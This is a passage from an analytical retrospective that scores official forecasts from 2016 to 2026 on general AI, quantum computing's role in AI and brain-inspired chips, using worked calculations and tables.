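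2025 to 2030: (1,000 ÷ 400)^(1/5) ≈ 1.20, or 20 per cent a year

These are the growth rates of a healthy industry expanding steadily. Nothing in them suggests that the State Council expected a new kind of AI to arrive mid-period and change what the industry sold.

### Why officials expected narrow AI to stay narrow

The clearest statement of the official view is in the National Science and Technology Council's first report of 2016. The council wrote that "a broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. It explained in a footnote that every narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, which had made it "infeasible" to generalise a single narrow solution into broadly intelligent behaviour.

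This accurately described the previous 60 years. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could not play draughts, and a speech recogniser could not label a photograph. The council also had good reason to distrust optimists. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, when it actually took 40 years, and that early forecasts about automatic translation had been just as wrong. It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which placed general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made.

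The council then drew a stronger conclusion than this history supported. It said it was "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from success at one task to a much broader range of abilities. That is true of chess, because a chess program improves without learning anything except chess. But to guess the last word of a detective story, a model has to keep track of the characters, and to continue a page of algebra, it has to do some algebra. Text prediction is a single narrow task by the council's definition, yet a system must acquire many other skills to keep improving at it. The council overlooked this possibility when it considered whether engineers could extend a narrow solution to more tasks.

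Other officials reached the same view. The House of Lords committee reported "little to no progress" towards general AI, citing evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Two months later, in June 2018, Barbara Comstock, who chaired the House research subcommittee, opened a hearing in Congress by saying that a machine that excels at poker can't park a car and that general AI was decades away. Tim Persons, the GAO's chief scientist, thought it "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all", according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Asked to defend this, Persons said that human intelligence was very hard to imitate because nobody had properly defined or understood it. In practice, developers could work without a definition because they needed only a measure of error that fell as the model improved.

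Most of these statements were about AI that matches people at everything, and Persons's "fully achieved" may yet prove right. The more serious mistake was to have only two categories, narrow AI and fully human-level AI. If human-level AI was decades away, all AI until then would have to be narrow. A model that can write software, summarise a contract and explain a joke, but still makes mistakes that a child would not, fits neither category.

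Governments planned separate AI programmes for health, transport and defence because they expected each sector to use separate systems. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, published in April 2021, still sorted systems mainly by their intended use, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law passed in 2024.

The National Science and Technology Council could fairly say that its forecast did little harm to its safety policy. It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified, and should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding longer-term research. This defence is weaker for research and industrial policy, where expecting one model to do many jobs would have changed what governments needed to buy, measure and regulate.

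### The three milestones

The same council asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and published the three kinds of answer they gave, with examples. The table compares these answers with the leading models of December 2026.

| Milestone | The council's example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at broader, less structured tasks | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person can | Reached for much work on a computer; not reached for the robot |
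| Unification of different styles of AI | One method for applications that used to need several | Reached |
| Transfer learning | A model trained on English to Spanish that quickly learns Chinese to French, or Russian poetry | Reached and exceeded |

Success at broader tasks is the hardest to judge. Today's models can carry out the many steps in a loosely worded request, such as finding out why a website is slow and fixing it. A single system can therefore cover what the council called "a wider range of less structured tasks". But no robot can do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. The cleaning robot example combined two problems, understanding an untidy room and handling the objects in it, and progress has been much faster on the first.

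The transformer is almost exactly the unifying method that researchers described. Developers use it for text, images, speech, computer code and protein structures, each of which had its own specialised methods in 2016. The council had summarised the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's account of five "tribes" of AI researchers, who relied respectively on logic, brain-like networks, evolution, probability and analogy. Networks have since taken over most of the problems that the other tribes worked on, whereas the word "unification" might suggest a theory that combined all five approaches. Network models now also use logic-based software, such as a proof checker, when a task requires it.

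Transfer learning, or applying what a system has learned on one task to another, was the technical challenge researchers mentioned most often to the council. The council imagined a translation model that could learn related tasks "much more quickly". Current models often need no further training. The same model can write a poem in Russian and then translate Chinese into French.

Transfer learning and unification are only partly successful predictions, since the council named them without a ranking or a date. The list is still the most perceptive passage on methods in any of the strategies, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast in the same report. In the first of the three answers, researchers described general AI emerging gradually as narrow systems took on more tasks, the path the council had dismissed 17 pages earlier.

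The council recommended that officials watch for these milestones. It wanted its machine learning subcommittee to report regularly to senior leaders, update the list as knowledge advanced and follow progress abroad, and it wanted companies to warn the government when a milestone was near. But the council's 2019 update of the research plan repeated the claim that systems like AlphaGo could be applied only to the tasks they were designed for, and that wider use would take significant re-engineering. DeepMind had already shown in December 2017 that a successor, AlphaZero, could master Go, chess and shogi with the same learning algorithm. AlphaZero was still narrow, because it had to be trained separately for each game, but adapting it to a new game took little re-engineering.

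### What could officials have known?

Officials in October 2016 could not reasonably have foreseen the transformer, which did not yet exist. By June 2019 the evidence was much stronger, and most of it was public.

| Date | Event | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Google's translation system handles Japanese to Korean after training on each language only with English | Close to the council's own example of transfer, a month after its report |
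| November 2016 | Eric Horvitz of Microsoft testifies to the Senate | Names learning without labels as a main research direction |
| June 2017 | Google publishes the transformer | Its inventors test it on two language tasks and plan to try images, audio and video |
| June 2017 | Google trains one network on images, speech, captions and translation | Shows that a single model can learn very different tasks, though not yet as well as specialised ones |
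| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT | After pretraining on books, it beats the best previous result on 9 of 12 language tests |
| February 2019 | OpenAI publishes GPT-2 | Attempts translation, summaries and questions without training for them |

Seven weeks after the council's report, Horvitz (2016) set out seven research directions in his Senate testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They included unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning for physical actions, and computing hardware for training large neural networks, all of which correspond to later drivers of progress. A fourth, "integrative intelligence", meant combining skills such as vision and language to do things that neither could do alone. Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's main research laboratory, gave the example of software that writes captions for photographs.

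An official who followed Horvitz's advice would have supported the right fields but would not have expected one model to dominate them. In the testimony, Horvitz described engineers assembling an integrated system from separate parts for speech, vision and language, whereas developers of general-purpose models train one network to do all of this work. Horvitz compared unsupervised learning to the way toddlers learn about the world and hoped that researchers "may one day" understand it better, but did not present it as imminent. The other research directions in the testimony, such as discovering causes from data and improving cooperation between people and machines, have been less important to progress.

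Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave Congress a more direct clue at the 2018 hearing. He said that engineers used to write AI software to solve "one specific problem at a time", but that all modern AI rested on the neural network, which could learn speech or vision depending on the data it saw. He added that new systems were starting to rely less on data labelled by people. His example was the first GPT, which OpenAI had published 15 days earlier and which, in pretraining, had "learned by reading 7,000 books". Brockman also told the subcommittees about the growth of compute.

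Brockman said that combining more compute with better algorithms might or might not be enough for general AI, but that "we can't confidently rule it out". He also told the members that the next five years were hard to predict. This was a better forecast than "decades if at all" because it acknowledged a range of outcomes that turned out to be very wide. But the members had a sensible reason to discount it, since Brockman's company needed people to believe in general AI.

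The early signs of general-purpose models were easy to miss. The transformer paper was one of thousands published on machine learning in 2017, and its main result was a better score at translation. The first GPT was clumsy by current standards, and its developers still had to train it separately for each test. An official could reasonably have read about either and seen another narrow success. By the time the National Science and Technology Council published its 2019 update, however, several laboratories had shown that training a network on a large amount of unlabelled text made it better at many language tasks at once. The update even cited OpenAI's study of growing compute in a footnote, to support investment in new hardware and software, but its description of recent progress mentions only "specialized, well-defined tasks".

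British ministers avoided the problem by declining to forecast. In a November 2018 debate on the Lords report, a minister agreed with the astronomer Lord Rees that predicting the next 20 years would be rash, and said Britain should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). This was wiser than making a confident but wrong forecast, but it gave departments little guidance on what to do first.

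### Where the 20-year forecast stands

The council forecast that human-level AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years, and just under ten of those years remain. Whether the forecast has held so far depends on what counts as general AI, which the council described in two ways.

The covering letter refers to "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans". On a loose reading, the leading models of 2026 already meet this description, which would make the forecast wrong. These models can discuss almost any subject, write working software, solve difficult mathematics and learn a new task from instructions, and few people can match them across so many fields.

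The body of the report sets a stricter test, requiring behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A system with one serious weakness fails this test, and current models have several. They usually don't keep learning from experience after training, as a new employee does, and they can be unreliable in situations that people find easy. The council's research plan lists learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning among the abilities of a general system, and says it should learn interactively from experience. The stricter test is also closer to the definition Brockman gave Congress, a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work.

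Some legislators apply a very strict standard. In a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026), the engineer Lord Tarassenko used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, comparable to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than everyone. He argued that narrow AI had reached level 5 with AlphaFold but that general AI was "still only at level 1". Google DeepMind's researchers gave that rating to the chatbots of 2023. That rating is hard to apply to models that have since reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, even if their performance is uneven across tasks.

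The stricter reading is the fairer one for scoring, because the council wrote it as a definition. On that reading the verdict remains undecided, but the forecast looks much less safe than it did in 2016. Suppose that "very unlikely" meant a 10 per cent chance, spread evenly over the 20 years in the sense that each year without general AI left the next year's risk unchanged. After ten years without it, the chance for the remaining ten would be

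1 − √0.9 ≈ 5 per cent

Someone who still held the council's view in December 2026 would therefore have to put the odds of human-level AI by October 2036 at about 1 in 20. That person would also have to ignore the milestones. Suppose that researchers would reach two of the three by 2026 five times as often in a world where general AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by five:

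(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 5 ≈ 0.26

0.26 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 21 per cent

The factor of five is only an illustration, and a factor of ten would give about 35 per cent. Both figures are too high to be called "very unlikely". An official who took the council's list of milestones seriously would have dropped that phrase by now, even while insisting that general AI has not yet arrived.

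## Has quantum computing driven AI progress?

Quantum computing did not drive AI progress between 2016 and 2026. No developer of a leading model has reported training or running it on a quantum computer, and the decade's gains would have been about the same if nobody had built one. Officials did have a reason to expect otherwise, because in 2008 researchers had found a quantum algorithm that seemed able to make some of the mathematics behind machine learning exponentially faster. Researchers have since found that most of this speedup disappears when the data comes from ordinary sources such as text, photographs and sales records.

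### Who linked quantum computing to AI

Lamar Smith, chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, made the boldest official claim at the hearing of 26 June 2018. "Multiple technical disciplines, including quantum computing science, converge to form AI," he said, according to the transcript. Smith was a sponsor of the National Quantum Initiative Act, which the committee was due to amend and vote on the next day. He predicted that practical uses of quantum research would lead to discoveries "especially in the field of artificial intelligence". He added that, by some accounts, China was investing $10 billion in quantum research, while US federal spending was about $250 million a year.

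Smith's statement was wrong as a description of AI in 2018, because the field ran on conventional chips. His expectation of discoveries counts as a forecast, but he gave no date for it. Congress passed the act that December, authorising about $1.2 billion over five years and calling for a ten-year plan.

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council treated quantum-accelerated machine learning and quantum AI processors as long-range research. It wanted the processors to be "high-performance and high-bitrate", in DigiChina's translation, and the finished systems to exchange information with the outside world in real time, but set no dates or performance figures.

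Most governments covered quantum computing and AI in separate documents, and so avoided wrongly predicting that quantum computing would drive AI progress. The American National Science and Technology Council published a report on quantum information science in July 2016, three months before its AI reports, and a national quantum strategy in September 2018. Its AI research plan cited GPUs and brain-inspired chips as ways to improve hardware. Britain had run a quantum programme since 2014, with research hubs for sensors, imaging, communications and computing. France announced its quantum plan in 2021, nearly three years after the Villani report. The European Commission's AI paper of April 2018 listed quantum research among related investments, alongside supercomputers and brain mapping, but did not explain how quantum computers would improve AI.

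### The algorithm behind the hope

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum equivalent, is a very small physical system, such as a single trapped atom or a superconducting circuit. Two numbers called amplitudes describe its state, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the result is 0 in 36 per cent of cases and 1 in 64 per cent. The measurement destroys the original amplitudes.

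A group of qubits has an amplitude for every possible combination of 0s and 1s, so 30 qubits have 2³⁰, or about a billion, amplitudes. A single operation can change all of them at once. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other. A quantum algorithm is a series of operations that cancels the amplitudes of wrong answers and strengthens those of right ones.

This looked promising for machine learning because fitting a statistical model to data often comes down to solving a large set of linear equations. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, showed how a quantum computer could do this. A tiny example shows the idea:

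2x₁ = 6

4x₂ = 4

The solution is x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The quantum computer starts with amplitudes in the ratio of the right-hand sides, 6 to 4. It then divides each by the factor on the left, the first by 2 and the second by 4, which leaves amplitudes in the ratio 3 to 1. Real equations mix the variables, so the algorithm first has to break the problem into independent parts like these two and estimate the factor for each.

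With N equations, the time a conventional computer needs grows at least in proportion to N. The quantum algorithm's time grows with a power of the logarithm of N, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. Harrow and colleagues' result requires that most of the numbers in the equations are zero, that the largest of the factors is not too many times bigger than the smallest, and that the user wants a summary of the solution rather than the solution itself.

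Experts were still excited about the algorithm in the year of Smith's statement, but they already knew about one of its main problems. *Quantum linear systems algorithms*, a primer published that February (Dervovic, Herbster and colleagues, 2018), called the algorithm "an important algorithmic primitive" with a wide range of uses, and also discussed "the important question of loading data into a quantum computer".

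### Why the speedup shrank

*Quantum algorithms* (2015), an overview of the field, stresses that the algorithm takes one quantum state as input and produces another as output. Both the input and the output cause problems.

In the example above, the final amplitudes are about 0.95 and 0.32, so a measurement gives the first variable nine times in ten and the second one time in ten, but never the values 3 and 1. A user can estimate their ratio by repeating the calculation many times, but recovering all the values in a large problem takes at least as many steps as there are values. A user can get some summaries of the values in fewer steps. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives an example in which every variable is either 1 or −1, and a user can estimate from the quantum state roughly what fraction are −1. Such a summary can be useful in physics or engineering, but it is much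 less useful to an AI developer, who needs to store every weight in a trained network.

Loading the data is just as serious a problem. Reading a billion numbers from a disk takes a billion steps, which cancels the benefit of an algorithm that can then process them in a few dozen steps. Researchers proposed a special quantum memory to avoid this. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, object that the conventional processors needed to keep such a memory working could often solve the computational problem by themselves.

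In March 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum learning algorithm for recommending products to customers, designed together with a data structure for loading the customers' ratings. It was exponentially faster than any known conventional method. On 10 July 2018, two weeks after Smith's statement, Ewin Tang published a conventional algorithm that did the same job almost as well, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024). Tang, who was 18, had been trying to prove that no such algorithm existed.

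Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, noticed that the data structure gave a conventional computer an advantage too. Suppose a customer has given two products scores of 3 and 1. The data structure lets an ordinary computer pick a product at random with probability proportional to the square of its score, so it picks the first product with 90% probability. Measuring the quantum state would give the same odds. Large scores carry most of the information about what customers like, and customers fall into a fairly small number of types, so a modest sample chosen this way is enough to make a recommendation. As with the quantum algorithm, the time needed barely depends on the number of customers or products.

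Tang's algorithm was not practical, and Tang said that it could not be used directly. Its running time grew with roughly the twelfth power of the number of customer types, a factor of a trillion for ten types. But the algorithm showed that much of the apparent quantum speedup had come from a generous assumption about the data. Other researchers soon found similar conventional algorithms for several more quantum learning methods.

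Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, proved that in the worst case conventional algorithms of Tang's type need about the fourth power of the number of data look-ups that a quantum computer needs. If a quantum computer needs 100, a conventional one needs about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. They cite an estimate that a fourth-power speedup could be useful on early error-corrected quantum computers, whereas a quadratic one probably would not be. But the count of look-ups leaves out the work of building the data structure. The worst cases that match the example above also involve only about 10,000 equations, which a single GPU can solve directly in less than a second.

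### Quantum neural networks

Some researchers tried another approach, closer to deep learning, in which they built quantum circuits with adjustable settings and trained them like neural networks. In many large circuits, the slope of the error is almost zero nearly everywhere, a problem called a barren plateau.

Suppose that the typical slope halves with every two qubits added. At 50 qubits it is about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. Because measurement results are random, detecting a slope that small takes roughly one over its square in repeated runs:

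1 ÷ (2⁻²⁵)² = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

Adjusting one setting once would take about 36 years at a million runs a second. Conventional networks don't have this problem, because a GPU can calculate the slopes for billions of weights in a single pass.

Researchers have designed circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus, but *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) argues that these designs tend to be simple enough for a conventional computer to simulate. The known exceptions are artificial. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) still describes a possible trade-off between the ability to train a circuit and its advantage over a conventional computer. The 2023 paper leaves open that quantum circuits may still prove useful, because conventional neural networks also work far better than anyone can prove they should. Developers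 learned this by running large conventional networks, but quantum computers are still too small and error-prone for a similar test.

### The nearest thing to a quantum AI model

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, has come closest to using quantum hardware in a large language model. Its announcement, *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, describes a coding model that the company compressed and then retrained in September 2026. Part of the retraining data came from a smaller system that ran some of its steps on a 156-qubit IBM processor. The model is conventional, and the announcement comes from its vendor. Multiverse's claim that this is the first such model is useful evidence, because the company had good reason to look for earlier examples and apparently found none.

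The same company's researchers also inserted a quantum module into Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and reported better performance, according to *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* (Parker, 2026). The module added about 6,000 parameters to the model's 8 billion, less than one in a million. A conventional chip can easily reproduce an addition this small, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether quantum hardware is needed.

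### The best results on learning tasks

The best theoretical result is recent and much stronger than anything officials had in 2018. Zhao and colleagues proved that a small quantum computer can classify ordinary data using exponentially less memory than any conventional machine that processes the same stream of examples. The quantum computer reads each example, changes its state slightly and discards the example. These changes gradually build up the quantum version of the data that earlier algorithms assumed was already available, so the method needs no special memory.

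Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells, using conventional computers to simulate the quantum one. They estimated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could do the work of conventional programs that needed 10,000 to a million times as much memory. This comparison counts one qubit as one stored number, so even the largest of those programs would store at most 60 million numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up 240 megabytes, a small fraction of the memory in a phone.

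The advantage would grow with the size of the problem, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a few hundred error-corrected qubits could outperform even extremely large conventional systems. It is mainly an advantage in memory, however. They acknowledge that a conventional computer with enough memory might well be faster, and AI developers can buy memory. The quantum method also needs a great many examples:

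examples needed ≈ N × Q² ÷ ε

Here N is the size of the dataset, Q is the number of times the algorithm queries the data, and ε is the acceptable error. With a million items, ten queries and an error of 0.1, the quantum computer has to process about a billion examples without losing its state.

In September 2026, Markidis tried to adapt quantum oracle sketching to existing machines by using it to match DNA sequences (*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*). The method worked with relatively few examples, but the circuits were still too long for current quantum computers. These computers also accept jobs in batches, so Markidis had to prepare the data in advance on a conventional computer. The proof of a memory advantage does not cover that version.

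Quantum computers have done better at learning about quantum systems. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 qubits on a Google processor to learn properties of quantum states from far fewer experiments than conventional methods need. In *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026), Danaci, Patel and colleagues found in simulations that 30 to 40 imperfect qubits could learn a task that would otherwise take months or years of measurements, though they call the task "contrived". Both results involve data made up of quantum states, so they could one day help physicists and chemists, but they don't apply to a model that learns from text.

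### Current hardware

Stray heat or an imperfect operation can easily change a qubit's state. Engineers therefore spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across several physical ones to detect and correct errors. One of the smallest error-correcting codes uses seven physical qubits for each logical one, plus extra qubits to check for errors.

In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Perlin, He and colleagues (2026) used this code to run the 2008 linear equations algorithm. This was an achievement, but the equations were a toy problem. Their largest run of any algorithm used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, and the results were better than random guessing. Even 12 perfect qubits have only 4,096 amplitudes, which any laptop can track.

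Error rates are falling quickly. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine achieved a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000. Each increase in the size of the error-correcting code cut errors about 12-fold on average. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that speed is now the constraint. On IBM's 120-qubit processor, by contrast, a few weak qubits limited how much error correction could help (*Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, 2026).

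Companies have also announced that their quantum computers can beat conventional ones, but on tasks chosen because they are hard for conventional computers to simulate. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit processor produced a set of random numbers in 200 seconds that the company said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Better conventional methods later cut this to minutes. In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a similar result, and conventional methods again caught up with the examples they posted. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) matched one example on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and with much greater accuracy. IBM's processors may still be ahead on other tasks, such as the 78-qubit experiment in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling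 on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026). None of these tasks involves learning, and Qiu and colleagues note that useful applications need error-corrected machines that do not yet exist.

Supporters of quantum computing still describe its benefit to AI as a future one. In November 2026, the Australian company Diraq was testing a small quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney. Digital Journal's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026) reported the hope that such machines would reduce AI's energy use.

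### AI's help to quantum research

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main proof in Chakrabarti and colleagues' paper on the fourth-power gap. The researchers chose the question, then used that model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to extend the result. They spent much of their effort rewriting the proofs so that other experts could follow them.

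AI also helps run quantum computers. In 2024 Google researchers published AlphaQubit, a transformer that identifies errors in a quantum processor. It was more accurate than the best earlier methods, but too slow to correct errors as they happened. According to *IonQ and ORNL Cut Quantum Optimization Time to 28 Seconds* (Voss, 2026), IonQ and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a generative model to write quantum circuits, which cut the time for a 12-qubit problem from more than 11 minutes to about 28 seconds. This is convenient but not a breakthrough, because a conventional computer can easily simulate 12 qubits.

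### Scoring the quantum bets

| Bet | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing is one of the disciplines that form AI (Smith) | Miss | It was not true in 2018, and no leading model has depended on it since |
| Quantum research will produce discoveries in AI (Smith) | Miss for 2016–2026 | Quantum research has produced useful theory but no measurable gain in leading models |
| Quantum-accelerated learning and quantum AI processors (China) | Undecided | Long-range research in a plan that runs to 2030; no contribution to leading models so far |

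Smith's score differs from China's because Smith presented quantum computing as part of AI and expected results from it, while the State Council said only that such research might change the field. Greg Brockman made a more accurate forecast at the same hearing, and it did not depend on a quantum breakthrough.

The National Quantum Initiative Act had goals beyond AI, so quantum computing's failure to drive AI progress does not make the Act a mistake. Governments wanted quantum technology for chemistry, codebreaking, more precise sensors and secure communications. The threat to encryption alone justified some of the spending, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published new encryption standards designed to resist quantum attack. The cost was also moderate, since the $250 million a year that Smith quoted would have paid for about two training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

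The programmes also have time left. The American act called for a ten-year plan, running to 2028, and error correction has improved faster in the past two years than many physicists expected. For China's prediction to come true by 2030, a quantum processor would have to outperform GPUs at some part of training or running a large model, even after counting the time needed to load the data.

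## Have brain-inspired chips driven AI progress?

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips did not drive AI progress between 2016 and 2026. They remained research tools, while developers trained the leading models on GPUs and other chips built for ordinary neural networks. Governments that predicted gains from neuromorphic chips often predicted in the same passage that neuroscience would supply better algorithms and that chips specialised for ordinary neural networks would outperform GPUs. The prediction about specialised chips was correct, so a single verdict on "AI hardware" would be misleading.

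### What governments wrote

China's State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) contains all three bets. Its section on theory calls for research into how the brain encodes, recalls and learns information, as a source of new computing models. Its list of key technologies includes both "neural network processors" and "reconfigurable brain-inspired computing chips". The State Council put more emphasis on the brain-inspired chips, giving them a separate paragraph in which it anticipated systems with common sense. It wanted major breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" by 2030.

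The National Science and Technology Council expected hardware designed for AI to outperform GPUs, and its 2016 research plan gave only one example: neuromorphic processors, "loosely inspired by the organization of the brain". The main text described some of these as optimised for neural networks, but a footnote defined neuromorphic computing as hardware that can learn, adapt and physically reconfigure itself. A chip that simply multiplies numbers very quickly doesn't meet that definition. The council added no other example when it reissued the passage in 2019.

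US supercomputing officials were more cautious. The *National Strategic Computing Initiative Strategic Plan*, published by the initiative's Executive Council in July 2016, set out 10 to 20 years of research into alternatives such as neuromorphic and quantum computers, which might help conventional computers with particular kinds of problems. The council thought it was "still too soon to pick individual technology paths".

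The European Union had made its main investment earlier, in the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. In 2012 the consortium behind the project promised a new understanding of the brain, new treatments for disease and "new brain-like computing technologies".

### How a spiking chip works

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes a number to the next layer each time the network runs. A spiking neuron instead keeps a running total that rises with each brief signal, or spike, it receives and falls gradually between spikes. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own spike and the total resets to zero.

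Suppose that the threshold is 1, each incoming spike adds 0.4, and a tenth of the total leaks away at every time step. If spikes arrive at three steps in a row, the total goes:

0.4

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.76

0.76 × 0.9 + 0.4 ≈ 1.08

The neuron fires on the third spike. If the spikes came ten steps apart, the total would never exceed about 0.61, so the neuron would not fire however many arrived.

This design can save energy because a neuron that receives no spikes does almost no computation. A spike is also either present or absent, so the chip only has to add a weight, which takes less energy than multiplying by it. The largest saving comes from placing each group of neurons beside the memory that holds its weights. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules,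 compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which gave researchers reason to hope for very large savings.

### Why deep learning suited other chips

The threshold that makes spiking neurons efficient also makes them hard to train. Training follows the slope of the error, but in the example above, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.41 changes nothing, because the neuron still fires on the third spike. At 0.53 it fires on the second. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Researchers work around this with a surrogate gradient, a smooth curve that replaces the sudden jump during training. They usually train on GPUs, and simulating every time step makes this slower than training an ordinary network.

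Training also removes much of the advantage of keeping memory close to the processor. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and processes 1,000 tokens together. The chip needs a million weights and a million input values, and performs a billion multiplications with them, so it can use each number up to 1,000 times per fetch. A neuromorphic chip saves most when it handles one item at a time, but developers train large models on many items at once.

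Specialised chips instead made these large multiplications faster. In May 2016 Google announced its tensor processing unit (TPU), built around a grid of 65,536 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Google later reported that the TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and ordinary processors of its time. Nvidia put similar circuits, called tensor cores, inside its GPUs in 2017. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 134 trillion for its general-purpose circuits. Without tensor cores, a developer would need about seven times as many chips for the same training run.

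GPUs had commercial advantages too. Nvidia had offered tools for general-purpose programming since 2007, and sales to video game players paid for large-scale manufacturing. Researchers then tended to pursue ideas that ran well on the hardware they had, an effect the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls "the hardware lottery". This effect is a reasonable defence of neuromorphic chips, which might have had better software and training methods if history had gone differently. But TPUs also started with no outside users, and succeeded because they ran the networks developers already wanted. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80 per cent of AI chip revenue.

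### The main neuromorphic projects

| System | Year | Developer | Size | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 2014 | IBM | 1 million neurons | Used about 70 milliwatts |
| Loihi | 2017 | Intel | About 130,000 neurons | Could adjust its own connections |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 (full machine) | University of Manchester | 1 million processor cores | Simulates brain circuits in real time |
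| Tianjic | 2019 | Tsinghua University | About 40,000 neurons | Ran spiking and ordinary networks together |
| NorthPole | 2023 | IBM | 256 cores | Runs ordinary networks, without spikes |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Intel | 1.15 billion neurons | Uses 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Zhejiang University | Over 2 billion neurons | Uses 960 chips and about 2,000 watts |

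Officials had good reason to be interested in brain-inspired chips in 2016, when researchers showed that IBM's TrueNorth chip could classify 1,200 to 2,600 images a second on no more than 275 milliwatts, with accuracy close to the best available. However, the researchers had trained the networks on conventional computers, so the result showed only that the chip was good at running trained networks.

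Engineers have since built much larger systems, but these are still far less efficient than a brain. Hala Point uses about 2.3 millionths of a watt per neuron at full power:

2,600 watts ÷ 1.15 billion neurons ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ watts

A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron, which is about one ten-thousandth of what the machine uses. This comparison understates the brain's advantage, because the machine has about 110 connections per neuron, while a biological neuron typically has thousands.

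Two of the teams moved towards conventional neural networks. Tsinghua researchers had their Tianjic chip steer a riderless bicycle, using spiking networks for some parts of the task and conventional networks for others. IBM went further with NorthPole, which keeps memory beside computation, as TrueNorth did, but replaces spikes with low-precision arithmetic. On a standard image recognition test, NorthPole processed about 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a GPU made with similar manufacturing technology.

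### Language models on brain-inspired hardware

NorthPole has produced the most practical results so far. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype with 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model for 28 simultaneous users, each receiving a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone can read. If each copy serves 28 users, the whole system produces about 30,000 tokens a second and uses roughly one joule for each.

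The drawback is that each copy of the model needs 84 cards, because a NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 4 gigabytes, and a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700 cards, or 13 full racks. They argue that many businesses would do better with small specialised models, which may be true but doesn't help developers trying to build more capable models. Developers also have to train their models elsewhere, because the system only runs them.

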